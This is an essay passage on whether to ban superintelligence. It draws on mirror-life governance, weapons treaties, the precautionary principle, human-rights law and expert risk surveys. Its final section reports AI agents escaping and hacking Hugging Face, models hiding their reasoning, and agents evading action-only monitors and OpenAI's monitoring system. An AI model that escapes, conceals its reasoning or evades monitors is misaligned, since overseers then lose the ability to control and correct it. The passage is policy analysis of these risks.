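Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often note that governments have banned dangerous technologies before. Chesterman lists human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as "positive examples of red lines", though he warns that prohibition may drive AI work underground or offshore. Mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism that scientists have been trying to prevent since 2024, is a closer precedent than these. Nobody has made it, someone could make it without meaning harm, and a single escape could threaten life across the planet.

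### Bacteria built backwards

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules at once, but scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that they could do so in ten to thirty years.

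In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had themselves had the long-term goal of creating them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems depend heavily on molecules that fit each other, and a reversed molecule often doesn't fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that lets immune cells display pieces of an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed their host, which could be a person, a cow or possibly a wheat plant.

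Mirror bacteria might also thrive outdoors. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce would probably fail. Food would be harder to find because many nutrients are also left- or right-handed. But *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that are neither, and engineers could give a mirror strain the ability to digest ordinary glucose. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species with few predators, and infect people, animals and crops repeatedly.

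Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacteria might evolve out of this dependence, and that another laboratory could remove it fairly easily once the first mirror bacterium existed. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The benefits of creating the bacteria look small. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make such molecules without bacteria.

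Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they give no probability of disaster. They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger isn't extraordinary. They would also stop scientists from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would allow most research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells.

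A mirror microbe that killed people, livestock and crops everywhere would harm those alive at the time badly enough to justify preventing it, without any appeal to human dignity or the value of future generations. Mirror life is therefore a good precedent for acting before anyone has been hurt, but it does little to show that humanity has a claim beyond those of its individual members.

### Agreement without a law

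Scientists accepted the warning unusually quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings.

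UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) found no sign of one in February 2026. Several American funders had refused to pay for work to create mirror life, but the British funder UKRI had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In the same piece, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not at least ruled out research that leads directly to mirror life.

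Rules about the earlier steps toward a mirror cell are harder to agree on. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would bring a mirror cell closer, but it could also make it easier to manufacture drugs outside cells. Fady would rather nobody made one. RAND's researchers have considered using the existing treaty on biological weapons to ban mirror cells outright, but the treaty wouldn't settle the matter because it allows peaceful uses, and a company could want mirror bacteria for making medicines.

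Even with broad agreement among scientists and little to lose, the main protections are still voluntary restraint and the difficulty of the work. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might overcome that difficulty sooner.

Some experts doubt that mirror life is a serious threat. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes one who takes it "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making it. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside very controlled conditions. The evidence on immunity is also incomplete. Some sugars that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones occur in different mirror forms across species, so mirror bacteria might be easier for the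 immune system to detect than the warning suggests.

Mirror organisms are still a long way off, which is a reason not to panic, but it also makes a ban easier because nobody has to close a laboratory or dismiss a workforce. Robinson's doubt about how they would behave is more serious. Fady wants to reduce that doubt by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which scientists can do without building anything alive.

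### Five technologies compared

Superintelligence differs from cloning, the two kinds of weapon and mirror life in ways that matter for a ban. The superintelligence column describes the harm that opponents of the technology fear.

| | Reproductive cloning | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Mirror life | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Injury to the child, perhaps inequality | Disease, perhaps a pandemic | Mass death, perhaps the end of civilisation | Lethal infection across many species | Extinction or lasting loss of control |
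| Expert agreement | Strong that it is unsafe | Strong | Strong on the effects, weak on deterrence | Strong, with some dissent | Weak |
| Benefits given up | Few | Few | Deterrence | Few | Possibly enormous |
| Military value | None | Low for major powers | Very high | Little or none | Very high if controllable |
| Clarity of the banned act | High | Depends on purpose | High | High for a living cell, low for earlier steps | Low |
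| Ease of checking | Moderate | Low | Fairly high | Low to moderate | Moderate now, probably falling |

The feared harm from superintelligence is at least as grave as any other in the table, but the remaining rows, including expert agreement, are less favourable to a ban. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet all three companies went on building more powerful models. The warning about mirror bacteria is easier to believe because the biologists who wanted to make them gave up that goal.

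Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics. This is a fair reason to discount executives' warnings, but not the same warnings from academics and campaigners with no product to sell.

Jecker and colleagues also list medical benefits that a halt might delay. AI has helped find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and it can predict the shapes of proteins that drugs must fit. None of this required superintelligence, so a narrow ban would have allowed it. They reply that it may be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous. If they are right, a ban wide enough to be safe would sacrifice far more benefits than the ban on cloning, which denied a way of having children to the very few people who wanted it.

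#### Military value

Governments have sometimes given up useful weapons. Chesterman cites chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and argues that states accept such limits when their rivals are bound too. But the nuclear powers that gave up biological weapons kept their nuclear arsenals.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by the chief executive of ControlAI, argues that superintelligence is different because it would be an agent with its own objectives, and no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. If everyone believed that, superintelligence would have as little military value as mirror bacteria, which would infect the attacker's population too. But a government that thought it had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence might see it as the most valuable weapon ever made. Miotti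 also reports a general's statement that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours, and defence ministries could conclude from this that they need such a model before their rivals have one.

Advocates of a ban therefore have to persuade governments that control will probably fail, or that even a modest chance of failure is unacceptable. Pointing out how destructive the technology could be is not enough, and might make governments want it more.

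#### Describing and detecting the banned act

Human cloning and mirror life each involve a distinct event that a ban can target. For cloning, it is starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, and for mirror life, it is creating a cell that lives and divides. The stages before a mirror cell are less distinct. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) describes ordinary synthetic cells as a continuum, from chemical mixtures that cannot reproduce to entities with a genome, and argues that rules based on fixed categories fit them badly. AI development has no clear boundaries at any stage, and no event comparable to a first cell division marks the arrival of superintelligence. The British bill therefore has to rely on precursor skills and automated research.

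Nuclear law relies partly on a physical difference between civilian and weapons uranium. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can allow one and look for the other. This gap made possible the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for checks that they are not making bombs. Chesterman proposes a similar agency for AI, but AI has no comparable gap. The same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one, and a more capable model is often better at both kinds of work.

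AI chips are easier to find than a germ-weapons laboratory, which can fit inside an ordinary vaccine plant, as the Soviet Union demonstrated. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Large data centres consume as much power as small cities, and satellites can photograph them. The photographs show inspectors where to go, but not what a data centre is computing. Miotti expects this advantage in detection to disappear within years as algorithms and chips improve.

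A ban on superintelligence would also need better compliance than the earlier bans. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against germ weapons, and in 1979 its programme leaked anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The treaty was still worth having, because it kept most other countries from starting programmes of their own. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes, one successful violation could kill everyone. The same is true of mirror life, though far fewer people are trying to build it.

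Scientists' self-restraint is unlikely to fill the gap. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. They matched safety measures to the estimated risk and deferred the most dangerous experiments, and many countries turned their guidelines into law or conditions of funding. Chesterman explains that almost all of these biologists worked at public institutions and most of the world's leading researchers in the field could attend one meeting. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, held an AI conference at the same place in 2017, but the set of principles it produced became one of dozens. AI companies compete for customers and don't depend on a few public funders who could refuse to pay.

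### Which reasons still work

Protection of the genome doesn't carry over to AI, so an argument that draws on bioethics has to use a different part of it. A superintelligence could kill or rule everyone without altering any human genes, and French law on crimes against the human species would not cover its makers.

The argument from irreversibility applies well to AI, and better than it does to cloning. Society would have generations to respond to the birth of a few cloned or edited children, but might have no time to respond to a mirror bacterium in the soil or a hostile AI system with copies on thousands of machines. Nuclear weapons are easier to get rid of than either, as long as no one has used them, and South Africa dismantled the six it built.

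Annas and colleagues argue that nobody has a warrant to alter the species. This principle is weak against a clinic that edits a few embryos but much more convincing against a company that launches a superintelligence, because the company would be choosing for everyone, including people who had never heard of it. Applied to AI, the principle also has a limit that the original lacked, since a company that could show its system posed no unusual danger would need no more warrant than any other business.

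The fear of being ruled by something stronger applies to AI as well as to genetically modified posthumans. Bostrom answered this fear about posthumans by arguing that modified people would overlap with everyone else. That argument is less reassuring about AI systems, which don't marry into human families or share human bodies.

The burden of proof applied to mirror life carries over to AI only in part. Those who want to make mirror life must first show that it would be safe, and the Statement on Superintelligence sets a similar condition for AI developers. But biologists can learn a good deal about how a whole mirror bacterium would behave by testing mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. AI developers can study weaker models, but they need to know whether their methods of control will still work on a system more capable than any they have tried. If they can find out only by building that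 system, a moratorium could become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, answered Miotti's article by comparing a ban on superintelligence to a ban on jet engines in 1920. Frank Whittle did not run his first jet engine until 1937, so a legislator in 1920 could not have described the machine or said what would make it dangerous. A ban might have deprived the world of cheap long-distance travel. Engineers made jets safe by building them. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and later designers learned from it.

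The opposition to mirror life is a partial answer to LeCun's objection that a ban on superintelligence is premature. Scientists oppose creating mirror life at least a decade before anyone could do it, and few people call them foolish. But they know roughly what a mirror bacterium would be, because it would be a mirror image of an existing one. Nobody has a comparable blueprint for superintelligence, so LeCun could accept the case against mirror bacteria without giving up his objection.

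The Comet is a harder case for LeCun's analogy. Investigators could learn from the wreckage because the crashes killed only the people on board. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to design a safer one. The analogy therefore depends on early failures being small enough to survive, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they would be.

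The comparison with 1920 is also doubtful, because no company then was spending billions on jet engines or telling investors that it would soon have one. Miotti quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Rules also take a long time to agree on. Governments negotiated over a cloning treaty for about four years without reaching agreement, and Cuéllar and colleagues think ten years is not long for agreeing on technical rules about mirror life.

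### The bioethicist who cried wolf

Opponents of a ban can also point to many predicted disasters that never happened. In *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*, Holm (2017) complains that writers on bioethics have reused one argument since the recombinant DNA debates of the 1970s, changing only the technology. The argument is that evil people want mass destruction and a new technology will make germs easier, cheaper and less conspicuous to produce, so someone will probably use it for that purpose. Holm adds that superintelligent AI has more recently taken the place of the terrorist.

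The actual record of bioterrorism is much less dramatic than the predictions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in 1993, but the attacks failed so completely that the authorities learned of them only after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo metro in 1995. Holm also observes that predicting catastrophe lets scientists advertise how powerful their field is and gives politicians a reason for more surveillance. Scientists and politicians have the same temptations to predict catastrophe from AI.

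Still, we can learn little about the risk of extinction from the fact that no prediction of it has come true, because nobody would survive to record one that did. The record does show that people who warned of large but survivable attacks were too confident, which is a good reason to distrust forecasters who go straight from "someone could do this" to "someone probably will". It is a weaker objection to the fear of losing control of AI, because that doesn't require a malicious person with laboratory skills.

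Holm's best argument is that a terrorist attack that killed a million people would lead governments to impose such strict controls that a larger one would become much less likely. Bioterrorism would therefore threaten humanity only if the worst attack came before a smaller one had frightened governments into acting. The US government has begun to respond to AI in a similar way. Miotti says that Mythos's hacking ability led the Trump administration to set up voluntary reviews of new models, and that the administration later used export controls that forced Anthropic to disable two of them. Miotti thinks this response is far too weak. Holm's argument doesn't work for mirror bacteria, because the first escape might already be catastrophic, and it works for AI only if dangerous systems fail visibly before they are strong enough to resist correction.

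Jecker and colleagues also call it inconsistent to halt AI development because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to do so. But a government that neglects one danger still has reason to prevent another, and it is easier to stop a machine from being built than to dismantle thousands of warheads. The objection is stronger against campaigners who claim to care about extinction in general but say nothing about the other risks.

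Recombinant DNA is the precedent that counts most against a permanent ban. Governments relaxed the safety rules within a few years and the feared epidemics still did not follow, so the precautions can't be the only reason they never happened. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. The scientists who called for the moratorium had overestimated the danger, but their mistake did little harm because they let experiments resume soon after the meeting at Asilomar. If they had persuaded governments to prohibit the work permanently, governments would have had to repeal the ban before those patients could have their insulin.

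## How much evidence of danger does a ban need?

The Asilomar biologists had incomplete evidence both when they paused their experiments and when they resumed them. Legislators may act too late if they wait for proof of a danger, but they will forbid many harmless things if they act on every suspicion. Since the 1980s, lawyers and philosophers have argued about how much evidence to require, mostly under the name of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it.

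### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

In a 2002 article, the philosopher Neil Manson showed that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each specifies a kind of damage, how much evidence must link an activity to that damage, and a remedy that governments should then apply. People who disagree about the principle have usually specified these three things differently.

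Weak versions of the precautionary principle only stop governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. One example is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the International Court of Justice quoted in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still decide that a measure costs too much. Most opponents of a ban on superintelligence could accept this principle, since few of them demand full certainty.

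Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as Annas and colleagues did with cloning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, if people do not fully understand an activity's potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". Nobody fully understands the effects of a large language model or a new social network, so a government that took this literally would have to stop both.

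The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he defends a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He argues that regulators should leave a large margin of safety against such risks and choose the cheapest way of getting it. This principle seems to suit AI, but it doesn't specify how realistic a catastrophe must be before it applies.

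### A ban has dangers of its own

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". If a regulator holds back a new vaccine because it might hurt someone, other people may die of the disease. Nobody fully understands the effects of either decision, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein argues that people who think it is a clear guide are looking only at the dangers that already frighten them.

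A ban on superintelligence might deprive patients of cures, and if one country stopped alone, a rival might build the system first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count being overtaken among the dangers of an AI race, along with war and loss of control. They still oppose racing, because at most one country can win and a country that races may lose anyway.

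Manson found a similar problem in any rule that treats the mere possibility of catastrophe as enough evidence. Cutting greenhouse emissions might conceivably cause an economic collapse that leads to nuclear war, so a rule meant to stop global warming could also forbid cutting emissions. Such a rule could likewise forbid a ban on superintelligence, because the ban might conceivably leave humanity helpless against a plague that only a superintelligence could cure.

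Defenders of precaution often reply that an unnecessary ban is a better mistake than allowing extinction, because a legislature can repeal the ban. This is a good reason to prefer that mistake, although the deaths of patients during a ban are also irreversible. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the idea more exact by showing that when a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more about it, waiting has a benefit beyond that of caution alone. Because this benefit comes from learning, the argument supports a moratorium during which research continues. It gives little support to a permanent ban, and even less to one that also stops the research.

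The philosopher Daniel Steel has the best answer to Sunstein. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he requires a precaution to be proportional, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it under the same standard of evidence. It is efficient if it is the least harmful of the precautions that would work.

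The precautionary principle forbids both building superintelligence and banning it if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough evidence, and forbids neither if proof is required. In his discussion of climate change, Steel uses a standard in between, which requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause a catastrophe. Loss of control arguably meets this standard, because researchers can describe how it would happen and have seen some of the early steps. The claim that a ban would end humanity meets it less easily, because someone would have to show that a particular disaster is coming, that only a superintelligence could prevent it, and that people would control the superintelligence well enough for it to do so.

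Efficiency is a bigger obstacle for supporters of a ban. If licensing and monitoring would prevent the catastrophe, Steel's principle favours them over a ban because they preserve more of the benefits. So supporters need evidence of danger and evidence that lesser measures would fail.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Some opponents of a ban suspect that its supporters are using the size of the possible disaster to make up for a lack of evidence. Bostrom illustrated this kind of reasoning with a story in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastically large reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if Pascal decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt, and Pascal has to hand over the wallet.

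The trick works only if the possible reward has no upper limit. If legislators count only people now alive, extinction would mean about 8.2 billion deaths, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of it amounts to less than a hundredth of a death on average, which they can ignore. If they count 10⁵⁸ possible future people, they would have to treat the same chance as a loss of 10⁴⁶ lives. The objection about tiny probabilities is therefore a serious problem for bans based on the total view, but a fairly small one for bans based on the danger to people now alive.

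A regulator could ignore dangers whose probability falls below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he does not worry about. But a company could divide a dangerous project into a hundred stages that each fell below the threshold. The regulator would have to apply the threshold to the whole programme, which would require knowing where the programme ended.

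AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction are mostly in whole percentages. The more serious objection is that nobody has good grounds for any estimate, high or low.

### Must governments act already?

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law in Hong Kong, argue that states are obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, without waiting for a scientific consensus or a new treaty. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law, which has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They think it applies to AI because many leading researchers warn of irreversible harm, even though others disagree. They also cite the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, and note that human-rights bodies have begun to interpret this obligation in a precautionary way.

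#### Precaution as a general principle

Lawyers dispute whether precaution is a general principle of international law, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. The International Court of Justice came closer in 2025, when it held that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty, and that a state fails to exercise due diligence (a proper effort, though not guaranteed success) if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

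The International Court of Justice wrote that precaution, "where applicable, guides States" in working out what the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment requires. On that account, precaution affects how a state must perform a duty it already has. Applying it to AI therefore requires a duty that covers AI, so the argument depends heavily on the right to life.

#### Enough danger to trigger a duty

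The Court measured risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and it required more of states as either rose. No harm is more severe than extinction, so even a modest probability might create some duty. But the Court set a "stringent" standard for the climate because it considered the risk "indisputably established", relying on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel, whereas the risk of extinction by AI is still disputed.

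Another part of the climate opinion applies more easily to AI. It says states must "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government could not cite a lack of evidence without trying to collect any. It would have to test advanced models or require companies to give access to someone who could.

#### What the right to life requires

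The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, is the most detailed official interpretation of the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It does not bind governments, but it carries weight because the Committee's experts monitor compliance with the treaty. The Committee interprets the right as requiring states to protect people from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies, and holds that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. States must also ensure that companies based on their territory do not foreseeably endanger lives abroad.

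All this supports Druzin and colleagues' argument. A government that let a company risk people's lives could not defend itself by pointing out that the company was private or that no one had died so far. But a threat can be conceivable without being reasonably foreseeable, and the Human Rights Committee mentions the precautionary approach only in its paragraph on the environment. Even there, the Committee discussed whether states should take "due note" of the approach or have "due regard" for it, and chose "due regard", which is stronger but still doesn't require precaution to prevail.

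Druzin and colleagues therefore turn to decided cases, which are less helpful to their argument than they suggest. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. Two years earlier, the authorities had received an expert report warning of such an explosion. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee did consider rising seas that would threaten islanders' lives in ten to fifteen years. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to act.

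The better argument is that a right to life would be of little use if states could wait until a threat was certain. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the general comment, compared such waiting to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. This is a good reason for courts to extend the law to AI, but it doesn't show that they already have.

The right to life also belongs to each human being, so it can justify a ban only on the basis of harm to individuals. It does not cover the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, or a future in which humanity loses power but people still live comfortably.

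#### Prohibition or regulation?

If this duty exists, governments could probably meet it without banning anything. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. The European cases they cite call for rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, which imply that the activities will continue. The Human Rights Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state.

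Druzin and colleagues would like to go further and keep an AI product off the market until its developer fully understands its possible harms, including any threat of extinction. They concede that too few states accept reversing the burden of proof in this way. The International Court of Justice refused to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

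The Human Rights Committee has derived prohibitions from the right to life, but for weapons rather than AI. In a 1984 comment, it called the design, testing and manufacture of nuclear weapons one of the greatest threats to that right "which confront mankind today" and said that states should prohibit them, but the nuclear powers continued. In the 2018 comment that replaced it, the Committee still told states not to develop weapons of mass destruction, but added that they must do this "in accordance with their international obligations". A government that has joined no treaty against nuclear weapons might argue that it has no such obligation.

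The 2018 comment also has a passage on AI that supporters of a ban could use. The Committee thinks that states should not develop autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment "unless it has been established" that their use is lawful. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before anyone is hurt. Supporters could argue that a superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as an autonomous weapon. Opponents could reply that weapons are made to kill, so it is reasonable to ask their makers for a justification first.

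For civilian AI, a duty to prohibit would arise only if all milder measures were inadequate. If no licence condition or monitoring system could keep a superintelligence under control, a ban would be the only adequate way to protect life. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI takes a small step in this direction by requiring its parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, though they may decide that they don't need one.

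International law is more useful to a government that wants a ban than to campaigners trying to force one on a reluctant government. WTO judges have held that a state may base health measures on a respected minority scientific opinion. France's ban on asbestos survived a challenge under such rules in 2001, but the European ban on hormone-treated beef failed in 1998 because European officials had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. So a government could probably defend a ban on imported AI systems without a scientific consensus if it had assessed the specific danger it cited.

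### A prohibition that needs no evidence

Tzimas (2020) makes two arguments for prohibition in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, only one of which depends on evidence. According to that one, if people conclude that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence poses a medium or high risk of becoming hostile, human rights oblige them to stop the research at least "one step" before it reaches that level. If the risk is low, safeguards are enough. The argument is close to that of Druzin and colleagues, but its remedy is firmer. However, "medium" is vague, and researchers might not recognise the last safe step until they had passed it.

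The other argument would apply even if everyone knew that the system would be friendly. Tzimas argues that law rests on the assumption that humans are the most intelligent beings and has their welfare as its ultimate goal, a focus that human rights express. Equal or superior minds would give the legal order a new foundation. "No legal system can legitimize the destruction of its foundations", so human rights cannot make superintelligence legitimate.

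No safety test could undermine this humanity-level ground, but its premise about legal systems is doubtful. In November 1992 the parliament of Czechoslovakia voted to dissolve the country, and its legal order lawfully ended a few weeks later. It is also unclear that human intelligence is a foundation of the law. Judges protect a prisoner's right to life without first checking whether anything is more intelligent than humans. Human welfare is a more plausible foundation, and a friendly superintelligence might serve it well.

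Tzimas also describes, in some detail, a legal system in which humans and superintelligent entities both have "existential rights", and so presumably doesn't think that law would become impossible. The underlying worry is that humans would no longer be in charge, which a voter may reasonably want to prevent. But a ban for that reason rests on people's wish to govern themselves, which is a political choice and doesn't follow from the nature of law.

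### What experts estimate

The odds matter to everyone except Tzimas in the second argument, and most of the available estimates come from asking experts. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. Druzin and colleagues also say that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but that figure seems to come from a survey of different people.

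In the best-known survey, Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the same outcome happening because humans could not control the AI, although an outcome with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the outcome with any cause. This suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the wording influenced their answers. Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so neither median is an estimate of the probability of extinction alone.

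A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked about extinction alone, and had participants argue with one another to encourage them to think harder. The AI experts' median was about 3 per cent by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters, who had excellent records on questions about politics and economics. Months of argument hardly brought the two groups together. Both also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The typical superforecaster expected a system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. That is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't show that either group was wrong about extinction.

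Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, the panel still gave five risks a chance above 10 per cent.

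These alarming numbers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because the study also counts much smaller harms as catastrophes. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold. Of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent, one was environmental harm and another was inequality and unemployment. Few people expect either to cause human extinction by 2030.

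Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Their categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps design a biological weapon could belong in at least two. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 85 per cent. The overlap lowers the panel's implied figure, but it is probably still high enough for events to show whether the experts were exaggerating. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way.

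The Delphi method prevents one prominent expert from dominating the discussion, and it reduces disagreement that comes from misunderstanding a question. It can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has. Because the 272 experts read one another's reasons, their estimates are also no longer independent. A legislator can conclude from these studies that many informed people consider the danger real, but it would be a mistake to cite 5 or 21.5 per cent in the justification for a criminal law as if these figures were measurements.

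### Escapes and blind spots

Direct evidence about whether AI can be controlled, such as the July 2026 escape in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, is better than the forecasts. Earlier warnings about AI pursuing a goal by unwanted means relied heavily on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns the universe into paper clips. The break-in was a real example of this general problem, with a real victim but much lower stakes.

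Evaluators have also found weaknesses in the methods for catching such behaviour. Monitors often depend on the reasoning a model writes out while it works. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones at evading a monitor that saw only their actions.

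In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models. OpenAI's response is evidence that outside testing works, although the gap existed at one of the world's richest AI companies.

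None of this is evidence that AI will kill everyone. An AI system that escaped its operators would still have to stay free while people tried to stop it, acquire the means to overpower humanity, and use them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a task, which gives little reason to think they would have gone on to do any of these things. The UK institute's researchers told the models to escape, so their results concern the models' ability to escape, not their inclination to do so.

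Druzin and colleagues similarly separate loss of control from catastrophe. They say a superintelligence that nobody could control might still act in people's interests, an outcome they consider far from ideal but not catastrophic. Anyone who objects to disempowerment will already consider that outcome a great loss. For that person, evidence that people are losing control is evidence of the harm they fear, and whether escape would lead to extinction matters much less.

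The findings on oversight best support a ban on training more capable systems until independent testers show that monitors can reliably catch attempts to escape. Officials would not have to agree on a probability of extinction, and developers would know what they had to achieve. It is much less certain that good monitoring of today's models would be enough for a superintelligence, and supporters of a permanent ban think it would not be.

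### AI as normal technology

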